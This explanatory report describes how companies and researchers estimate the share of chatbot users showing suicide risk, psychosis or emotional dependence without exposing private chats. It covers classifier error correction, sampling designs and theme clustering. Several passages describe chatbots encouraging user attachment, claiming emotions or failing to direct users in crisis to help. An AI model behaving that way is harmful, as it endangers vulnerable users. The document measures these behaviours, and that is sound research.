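# Estimating sensitive behaviours in private chat logs without exposing users

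## What companies report about sensitive chats, and who could see the data

Companies that run AI chatbots store billions of private conversations. A small share concern suicide, psychosis, emotional dependence on the chatbot or attempts to misuse it. Measuring that share matters to regulators, researchers and the companies themselves. People could measure it directly by reading a large random sample of chats, but this could expose things that users have often told nobody else. Computer scientists and statisticians have developed several ways to estimate the share while limiting who reads what. Some use programs that label conversations automatically, while others use random noise or special hardware.

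### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). For each of three kinds of distress, the post gives a share of weekly active users and a much lower share of messages.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, if 800 million are active |
|---|---|---|---|
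| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column multiplies each share by the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month. The headline of ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* comes from the same calculation. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put weekly users above one billion. At one billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, if the share has stayed the same. The three rows can't be added to get a total because some users fall into more than one category. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of users showed at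 least one of the three.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that "even small differences in how we measure them can have a significant impact" on the result. It said that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as its users change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. For example, if OpenAI reported 0.10% next time, a reader could not tell whether fewer people were planning suicide or the company had tightened its definition, unless OpenAI also applied the old definition to the new chats.

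The post says little about method. OpenAI describes "taxonomies", detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations, and says that outside mental health and safety experts reviewed its definitions. In a footnote, it mentions a system that flags conversations and acknowledges that the system must raise some false alarms to catch a useful fraction of real cases. The post does not give the false alarm rate, the number of conversations examined, a margin of error or the week the figures cover. Readers therefore can't tell whether 0.15% means, for example, "between 0.14% and 0.16%" or "between 0.05% and 0.3%".

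### Prevalence and the unit of analysis

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given behaviour in a stated period. Whichever of these is counted is the unit of analysis. OpenAI's user shares are three to seven times its message shares because one worrying conversation is enough to include a user in the weekly count. That user's other messages that week, about recipes or homework, go into the denominator of the message share.

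Suppose that 10,000 people send 20 messages each in a week, and that 15 of them show signs of emotional attachment, in four messages each. User prevalence is 15 out of 10,000, or 0.15%. Message prevalence is 60 out of 200,000, or 0.03%. These happen to be OpenAI's two figures for attachment. In general,

message share = user share × (f ÷ m),

where f is the average number of flagged messages per affected user and m is the average number of messages per user of any kind. For psychosis and mania the user share is seven times the message share, so an affected user would have sent about one flagged message for every seven messages that an average user sent in total. Even this is shaky. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percent, its 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15.

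The calculation does not work for suicide because the two shares use different definitions. The user share covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit indicators and ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan). Under the broader definition, the share of users would be at least 0.15% and probably higher. The ABC7 headline about people who "talk to ChatGPT about suicide" describes an even larger group, which would include a student writing an essay on the subject or somebody worried about a friend.

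The period measured matters as much as the unit. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in any given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% of a fixed population of users, if they are different people every week (52 × 0.15%).

ABC7 News also reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure almost certainly comes from a test on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and it said that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's post doesn't include a failure rate for real conversations, only an estimate that the rate had fallen by 65%.

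### Figures published since

OpenAI's usage figures from 2026 mostly measure things other than sensitive chats, and they use different denominators. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published in June, draws on OpenAI Signals, a set of aggregated statistics about individual plans, from free to Pro. Any share calculated from that data is a share of people on those plans and would exclude accounts paid for by an employer. In July, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that, within one week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. The post gives no method for this figure, and the category is so broad that it seems to include almost any teen who uses ChatGPT.

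OpenAI's first report specifically on teen use followed on 7 October 2026. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, though the story doesn't give the period this share covers. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. That figure needs a comparison, since many chats would have ended within those five minutes anyway. None of these figures is an estimate of how many teens talk about self-harm.

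Classifying users as teenagers also introduces some measurement error. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, says the teen version is for users who give their age as 13 to 17 and users whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. If the October report counted the same group, its denominator includes some adults misclassified as teenagers and omits some teenagers misclassified as adults.

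### From whom a chat may need protecting

A person who confides in a chatbot may want to keep the conversation from the provider's staff, outside researchers, readers of whatever the provider publishes, and the provider itself.

AI companies already have people read chats, for reasons mostly unrelated to estimating prevalence. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve them. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to him that it also uses human review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team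 Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that reviews disturbing material, going through millions of ChatGPT messages, and cannot keep up. A method that counts sensitive chats without human readers would not reduce this existing review, but it would avoid adding more readers.

Sharing chats with outside researchers is a separate privacy risk, and deleting names first offers only limited protection. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much of a person's profile another reader could recover from the text alone. They drew 240 profiles from a large US health survey, each with 21 attributes such as age, occupation, region, depression severity and use of medication. A language model then played each person in a chat with a simulated support chatbot. It was told to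 treat personal information as private and to deflect when something felt too sensitive. A separate model read each finished conversation and guessed the attributes.

The model could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, and longer chats did not expose markedly more than short ones. The conversations were synthetic, and a model acting out a profile may drop more hints, or more stereotyped ones, than a real person would. However, Wang and colleagues found a similar overall volume of disclosure in real counselling transcripts. An occupation, a region and an age can be enough for a colleague or relative to recognise an unnamed person.

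Readers of a published result never see a chat, but a detailed enough table can still identify a person. If a table counts one user with a particular delusion in a small country, people who know that user might recognise them.

The provider of an ordinary chatbot needs the text of a conversation to answer it, so using the service already involves some exposure. Measuring prevalence can add to that exposure. If a program marks an account as "possibly suicidal", that mark is a new piece of sensitive data, which the provider could use for other purposes, lose in a breach or have to hand over to a court.

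The main methods deal with different members of this list:

- A classifier, a program that labels each conversation as showing a behaviour or not, spares users from having staff read their chats for the count, although the provider still holds both the chats and the labels.
- Theme clustering groups machine-written summaries of conversations by similarity and releases only the descriptions and sizes of the groups, which limits what staff, outside researchers and readers of the result can see.
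- Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely to come out the same if any one person's data were missing. It protects people from readers of the result, while the provider keeps the exact data.
- Randomized response changes each person's answer at random, with a known probability, before anyone collects it. This protects the answer from the provider too, but it cannot hide a chat that the provider has already stored.
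- A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's own operator should be unable to read. It addresses staff and, if the whole chat service runs inside it, the provider. Whatever leaves the enclave still needs protecting from readers.

### Private, accurate and checkable

Knowing who a method prevents from seeing the data tells us only whether the estimate is private. Whether it is accurate and whether an outsider can check it are separate questions, and the answers often differ. For example, publishing a random number would protect users' privacy but provide no information about their behaviour. Clinicians who read a full week of chats from 100,000 randomly chosen users might produce a much more accurate estimate, but they would see those users' private conversations. If OpenAI's 0.15% is right, they would still find only about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal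 planning, and chance alone could easily move that count by two dozen either way.

OpenAI's estimates may be accurate, and producing them may have exposed very few people, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. An outside verifier is someone, such as a regulator, auditor or academic, who wants to check a provider's estimate but is not allowed to read the chats. Today, such a person can check mostly how the product behaves. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts reached the parents.

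OpenAI disputed the result. A spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that much of the testing may have been over by then, Geo News reported. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and none of those produced a timely alert. Anyone with a few accounts can rerun the test, which takes time but doesn't involve real teenagers' chats. But because the test users were invented, the result can't be used to estimate how many real teenagers have such conversations. The same limit applies to a much larger evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation that simulated over 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make them realistic.

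OpenAI reported in its October 2025 post that clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The post has no matching figure for whether a user shows signs of mania or suicidal intent. If clinicians disagree about users as often as they do about responses, the true share depends partly on which clinician is asked, and no classifier can remove that uncertainty. Rare behaviours are hard to measure even when clinicians agree. When 99.85% of users do not show a behaviour, a classifier that wrongly flags only a few in every thousand of them will produce more false alarms than real cases.

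## Counting a rare behaviour with an imperfect classifier

To count a behaviour with a classifier, a provider draws a random sample of messages, removes names and other identifiers, and gives each message to a language model with a fixed question, such as whether the user says they plan to end their life. The model labels each message yes or no, and the provider publishes the share labelled yes. Some labels are wrong, so the provider also has to estimate how often the model errs and correct for it.

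### The pipeline in *How People Use ChatGPT*

The best-documented example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much people use ChatGPT for work and what they ask it to do. The team, from OpenAI and Harvard, used language models to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations into categories, and no team member read the messages. For example, one model labelled a user's latest message 1 or 0 depending on whether it was likely to be part of their job. The team published its prompts in full, so outsiders can use them on other chats, though not on the ones OpenAI used.

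OpenAI now uses the same classifiers for its Signals statistics. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the steps:

1. OpenAI draws 100,000 messages a month at random. It leaves out business accounts, users who give their age as under 18, users who opted out of having their chats used for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts.
2. A language model removes personal information from the text, and OpenAI detaches the message from the account that sent it.
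3. Another model, gpt-5-mini, picks a category. It sees up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation and at most 5,000 characters of each message.
4. OpenAI tallies the categories, adds random noise to protect privacy, and publishes the shares.

Signals has no category for suicide or psychosis, and the same pipeline would measure them poorly. People who have confided something painful may be more likely than others to delete the chat or to have opted out of training, which would leave too few of them in the sample. At the shares of messages OpenAI reported in October 2025, a sample of 100,000 messages would include about 50 on suicide and 10 with signs of psychosis or mania, and the count of 10 would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance. The pipeline also can't count users, because it detaches messages from accounts. To count them, OpenAI would have to keep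 each person's messages linked, for example with a random code in place of the account name.

Chatterji and colleagues used a second safeguard, a data clean room, to compare how people in different jobs use ChatGPT. An outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries, which returned totals, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. *How People Use ChatGPT* contains no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. Neither the researchers nor readers of the paper can see individual records, but the vendor still holds them. If a provider published a count only when at least 100 people showed a behaviour, rare behaviours would also be hard to report. For a behaviour shown by 0.15% of users, the provider would need about 67,000 users in each country or age group it wanted to report on.

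Because the team did not read private messages, it checked its classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to have their chats released. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper, points out that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Kappa was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13, barely better than chance, for the quality of the interaction. It's hard to say how accurate a classifier is when people can't agree on the right answer. And if 0.15% of conversations showed some behaviour, a sample of 149 would most likely contain no examples.

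Agreement can also be good overall when one category has a large error. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of its authors labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's answers. The author and the classifier agreed well (kappa 0.82) on whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters. A second classifier used Chatterji and colleagues' division into "asking", "doing" and "expressing", where expressing means neither seeking information nor requesting a task. It found 78% of the expressing conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing were correct. It therefore counted about 2.2 times as many as the human did (0.78 ÷ 0.35), and the paper treats the resulting share as an upper bound.

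### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction for errors

Two numbers describe how a yes-or-no classifier errs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and one minus the specificity is the false positive rate. Overall accuracy is almost useless for rare behaviours. If a behaviour has a prevalence of 0.15%, a program that never flags anything is right 99.85% of the time.

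Suppose that 0.15% of a million conversations show a behaviour, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Shows the behaviour | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is extremely good by most standards, yet it flags 0.235% of conversations, more than one and a half times the true rate, and only about 57% of its flags are correct. OpenAI made the same point in October 2025 with the example of a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gives the same figure, one in 10,000, for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, the classifier in the table would raise about 11 false alarms for every real case it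 found.

If the provider knows the two error rates, it can work backwards to the true share. Write π for the true share, p for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flagged conversations consist of the true cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp), and therefore

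π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that label text. With the numbers in the table, the correction gives (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.00135 ÷ 0.899, or 0.15%.

The correction recovers the right answer because the example uses the right specificity. A provider has to estimate it, and small mistakes do a lot of damage:

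| Specificity the provider assumes | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.26% |
| 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% (the true value) | 0.15% |
| 99.8% | 0.04% |
| 99.7% | below zero |

A mistake of 0.1 percentage points about the specificity shrinks the estimate by almost three quarters. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the provider believes the sensitivity is 80% when it is 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.17%.

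*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, which happens when a classifier is hardly better than guessing. In the example, the denominator is 0.899, large enough to avoid this problem. The estimate is still sensitive to errors in the numerator. The provider subtracts a false positive rate of 0.1% from a flagged share of 0.235%, so an error in either number carries over almost unchanged to a smaller result.

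When a classifier has very low sensitivity, a low flagged share doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language models that check the work of chatbots handling transactions, and uses a sensitivity of about 20% to illustrate the correction. If such a checker flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true share is 50%. If it flags almost nothing, there could be few problems or many that it can't recognise. A suicide classifier that recognised only explicit statements would have the same limitation.

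Changes over time are easier to measure than levels, at least in principle. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the false alarms largely cancel when the provider subtracts one month's flagged share from another's. A rise in the flagged share from 0.235% to 0.280% would then mean the true share had risen by about 0.05 percentage points, even if the provider had only a rough idea of the specificity. But specificity depends on what people write about. If a television drama about suicide led thousands of users to discuss its plot, the classifier might flag more chats even though no more users were at risk.

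### What it costs to measure the false positive rate

To measure a classifier's specificity, someone has to identify conversations that are truly non-cases and count how many the classifier flags. If the false positive rate is f and the provider checks n non-cases, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(f(1 − f)/n). Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points therefore takes about 100,000 non-cases. At one minute per conversation, reading them would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

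Even then, this source alone would give the corrected estimate a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 0.15% could come out anywhere from 0.13% to 0.17%. With only 1,000 non-cases, the provider would expect to see one false alarm and could easily see none or three. A measured false positive rate of zero would give a corrected estimate of 0.26%, and a measured rate of 0.3% would give a negative one.

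Measuring sensitivity takes far fewer labels than measuring specificity. With 100 true cases, uncertainty in sensitivity contributes about 0.005 percentage points to the standard error of the final estimate, less than half the contribution from specificity with 100,000 non-cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing a labelling budget between cases and non-cases to minimise the final margin of error. For a rare behaviour, almost all of the budget should go to non-cases. These are also the conversations there is least obvious reason to read, since nearly all come from people who have shown no sign of the behaviour.

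Calibration samples in published work are often tiny by comparison. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. They estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and applied the correction to 65,704. For a margin of error, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different papers, sensitivities and specificities, and took the middle 95% of results, which is a sensible way to account for uncertainty. But the model wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. That rate may be tolerable when a large share of pairs really are similar, but it is about 21 times the prevalence of a behaviour that occurs in 0.15% of cases.

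Human readers also produce false positives. If clinicians read a random sample and wrongly marked one non-case in 2,000 as suicidal, they would add 0.05 percentage points to a true share of 0.15%, however many chats they read. The 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported was about ChatGPT's responses, so it doesn't help to estimate this error.

Agreement figures also depend heavily on which chats the readers see. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task in 300 WildChat conversations, with equal numbers from each of three labels that a language model had assigned. The researchers agreed with each other on 62% of labels. Weighting the conversations to match the real mix of labels raised one researcher's estimated agreement with the model from 52% to 72% and the other's from 39% to 81%, which reversed their order. A provider that reports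 how well its classifier agrees with clinicians should therefore say how it chose the chats.

### From messages to users

A classifier that reads one message at a time has many chances to misjudge the same person. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, and a user sends 50 of them in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. A provider that counted every user with at least one flagged message would wrongly include 0.5% of users, more than three times the 0.15% it was trying to measure. For someone who sends 500 messages, the chance is almost 5%. The published share could therefore rise just because people were using the chatbot more.

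Bringing the false positive rate for users down to 0.1% would require a classifier that wrongly flags only about one message in 50,000. Checking this directly would mean reading everything that 100,000 unaffected users wrote in a week, about five million messages.

Real cases accumulate in the same way. If a user sends four messages about suicide and the classifier catches each with a probability of 60%, it will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. Sensitivity can therefore be much higher for users than for messages. *Catching One in Five* cautions against using a sensitivity measured on one unit of analysis to correct estimates for another.

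These calculations treat messages as independent, which is probably wrong. Someone writing a crime novel may set off ten false alarms in an evening, while most people set off none. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, looked for risky behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging attachment. In conversations from a study of delusions, when one response was flagged for a behaviour, the chatbot's next response was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to be flagged for the same behaviour. These flags include correct ones, so they don't show how false alarms cluster.

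If false alarms cluster, fewer than 0.5% of users would be wrongly included. But clustering would also make it less effective to count only users with two or more flagged messages. If errors were independent, that rule would cut the share of people wrongly included, among those who send 50 messages, from 0.5% to about 0.001%. It would do little about clustered false alarms like the novelist's, and it would miss anyone who mentioned a suicide plan only once.

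### Getting more from each chat that somebody reads

A provider can have people review a large fraction of the conversations its classifier flagged and a smaller fraction of the rest, rather than choosing conversations completely at random. It then weights each result by the number of conversations it represents, and no longer needs to know the classifier's specificity. In the example of a million conversations, reviewers might read 1,000 of the 2,349 flagged ones and 10,000 of the others. If 57% of the flagged conversations are real cases, they contribute about 0.135% to the estimate. The unflagged sample should contain one or two real cases that the classifier missed, which contribute the remaining 0.015%.

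*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a version of this for content moderation. A risk score sets each item's chance of being sampled but is never used as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but not biased. The sample must include some items with low scores. Akpinar and colleagues reviewed only responses that their detectors had flagged in several collections of chats, and acknowledge that this can't show how many cases the detectors missed or how common the behaviour was.

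Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small random sample that people have labelled with a large one that only the classifier has labelled. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which for a yes-or-no behaviour amounts to

estimate = λ × (flagged share in the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × flag) in the small sample.

Labels and flags are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term uses the classifier's count, and the second corrects it by the average error that people found. The number λ sets the classifier's weight. When λ is zero, the formula returns the share of cases in the human-labelled sample. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is bad, as long as the small human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the chats in question. If the classifier is useless, the sample sizes in *Power Analysis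 for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to those for ordinary sampling, so the method saves no labelling.

The table below compares the approaches, using the same classifier as before and a standard error of 0.013 percentage points.

| How the provider chooses chats to read | Chats read | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without using the classifier | about 92,000 | 138 |
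| At random, with prediction-powered inference (λ = 0.57) | about 44,000 | 67 |
| 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged | 11,000 | about 576 |

Oversampling flagged chats cuts the total reading by almost nine tenths, but readers see four times as many sensitive conversations, such as those in which somebody really is suicidal. Prediction-powered inference exposes the fewest of these. Which method is better for privacy depends on whether it is worse for strangers to read tens of thousands of mostly ordinary chats or several hundred of the most sensitive ones.

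Some companies avoid most human reading by having a stronger language model provide the "true" labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains that obtaining tens of thousands of fresh expert labels for each category would be much more expensive. It checks a language model's labels against an expert-labelled set and uses them as the reference for a cheaper classifier. Any mistakes in the reference carry over to the cheaper classifier, so comparing the two won't reveal them. For a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15%, the problem of false positives therefore moves from the cheaper classifier to the reference model.

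### Chats from people who agreed to share them

If somebody must read chats, the chats could come from users who have consented. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had opted into research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

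In September, a single flag out of four was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so the team raised the threshold to three in December. Flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224. Almost all the drop came from the new rule, since only 258 of the September conversations had three or more flags. A reader who saw only the two totals might have thought the problem had more than halved.

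Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing either system's results. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1.0%). The judge had flagged all six, for a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. It had also flagged five of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2% (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.7%). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a calculation that does not take a perfect score on a small sample as proof of perfect sensitivity.

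Under the three-flag rule, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers this to 1.6%, but the result ranges from about 0.5% to 2.1% as specificity varies across its interval. The 600 conversations that clinicians read give a range of roughly 0.4% to 2.2% on their own. Using the judge to label another 19,400 conversations barely reduced the uncertainty, because the team had only 594 non-cases for measuring how often it raised false alarms.

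The same test would be useless for a rarer behaviour, such as one found in 0.15% of conversations. The interval for specificity implies a false positive rate between 0.3% and 1.9%, and even the lower end is twice that prevalence. In the random sample from Ash, where 1% of conversations were cases, about 55% of the judge's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 15% would be correct at a prevalence of 0.15%.

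Stamatis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether Ash gave people in danger information about getting help. It did so in all six cases, so the random sample contained no failures. When a sample of n contains no events, statisticians often use the "rule of three": the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, because a higher rate would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. With 600 conversations, the limit is 0.5%. This limit applies to the share of all conversations in which someone at risk gets no crisis information, not to how common such risk is.

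A limit of 0.5% would be far too loose for estimating a behaviour that occurs in 0.15% of conversations. A provider that read 600 random conversations would have a 41% chance of finding no cases. It could then conclude only that the share was probably below 0.5%, which allows for anything from zero to more than three times the true share. To lower the limit to 0.15%, it would need to read 2,000 conversations and find no cases.

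People who opt into research may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the company, as Stamatis and colleagues note. Ash's users also come for mental health support, so their conversations would be a poor test of how a classifier handles the recipes and homework common in a general chatbot's logs. They are more useful for finding real cases that a classifier might miss. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages, though the chatbot itself interpreted the code correctly and provided crisis resources. A classifier that is given only the ten previous messages, like the one OpenAI uses for Signals, could not interpret the code if the user had explained it earlier than that.

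Users can also donate their chats to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated 825,000 interactions. This is a lot of text from a small sample of users. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the expected number among the donors would be less than one. Their ordinary messages could still help researchers find what triggers false alarms, although they would cover only the habits and interests of 300 people.

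### Synthetic and public chats

Synthetic chats can provide as many examples of a rare behaviour as a researcher wants, and reading them harms nobody's privacy. Akpinar and colleagues generated 47,062 chatbot responses using prompts designed to elicit eight kinds of risky behaviour. On held-out responses labelled by humans, their best detector caught 76% of cases on average, and 86% of its flags were right. The 86% figure is a poor guide to real traffic, where the behaviours are much rarer than in a collection built to contain them.

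The detectors gave widely different results on real conversations. On the same 10,066 responses from WildChat, the share flagged for at least one behaviour ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% across detectors. On conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, a language model flagged 26.7% of responses as claims to have a physical body. Many of these contained stage directions between asterisks, as is common in role-play. The researchers could not tell whether the model had correctly flagged real claims that the other detectors missed or had misclassified fiction. The synthetic data had excluded role-play, so an estimate of specificity from it would not have covered such chats either way.

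Akpinar and colleagues recommend testing on synthetic and public chats before release because routine review of live conversations exposes users to human readers. But they warn that calibration (adjusting a detector's scores so that they match real probabilities) "should not be assumed to transfer unchanged to deployment traffic". They did not test this on live chats. Similarly, the Rogan–Gladen correction lets a provider measure error rates on one set of chats and use them on another only if those rates are the same in both. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* notes that prediction-powered inference would require the same unsupported assumption if its correction term used labels from a separate sample.

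A provider can test how well public chats stand in for private ones because it has both. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final response to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used another model to look for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including poor handling of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The resulting rates typically differed from OpenAI's estimates from real traffic by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. The largest errors involved behaviours connected to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat, so predictions for ordinary conversation were better than average.

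This is impressive for conversations two to three years old, but it concerns what the models did, not what users were going through. People who knew their chats would be published may have avoided confiding in the chatbot, so WildChat could be a worse guide to how many users are suicidal than to how a model responds to them. Even a threefold error would turn a true prevalence of 0.15% into an estimate of 0.05% or 0.45%.

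## Grouping conversations by theme

Theme clustering groups summaries of conversations by similarity, so it doesn't need behaviours to be defined in advance, as a classifier does. The best-documented system is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which was built at Anthropic to study conversations with Claude and is now called Anthropic Insights. It is good at finding unexpected kinds of conversation but poor at measuring how common they are.

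### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Marta, a nurse, asks Claude at two in the morning for help answering a message from her sister in Porto. She mentions in passing that she has talked to Claude every night since her divorce and no longer tells anyone else how she feels.

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations before grouping them. For some analyses, they drew conversations at random, so each had the same chance of being included. For others, they drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations that contained them, which made a conversation with 200 replies about 20 times as likely to be included as one with ten. If people in distress have longer conversations, their share of the sample will be too high under the second method.

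Next, a small language model answers a fixed question about the conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and other proper nouns. Anthropic calls each question a facet. One facet is what the user's overall request was. For Marta, the answer might be "to write a reply to a relative's message", which omits the divorce and the nightly chats. If the question were how the user relates to the assistant, the answer might be "the user talked to the assistant every night after a divorce and had stopped confiding in other people". An analyst who asked only about requests would probably miss the dependence.

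An embedding model then turns the answer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Marta's answer to the question about the assistant would be near that of someone who confides in Claude after a bereavement, even if the two share few words.

The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres. Analysts choose k, which can run into the thousands. Tamkin and colleagues kept their values of k secret because someone running many coordinated accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would be too little to form its own group.

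Clio drops any group below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. If Marta had 300 conversations like this one and nobody else had any, they would not appear in the results.

If the group is large enough, a more capable model reads 50 summaries drawn at random from it and the 50 closest summaries outside it. The model writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, such as "Rely on nightly AI conversations after a loss". A language model then scores this text from 1 to 5 for how well it protects identities. If the description mentioned a nurse with a sister in Porto, it should get a low score, and Clio would remove the group. The score doesn't depend on how sensitive the topic is. One example in the model's instructions gives the top score to a description of severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in it points to a particular person.

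Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad themes and then open the narrower ones. The analyst sees each group's title, description and size, and Marta's conversation adds one to the size of its group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

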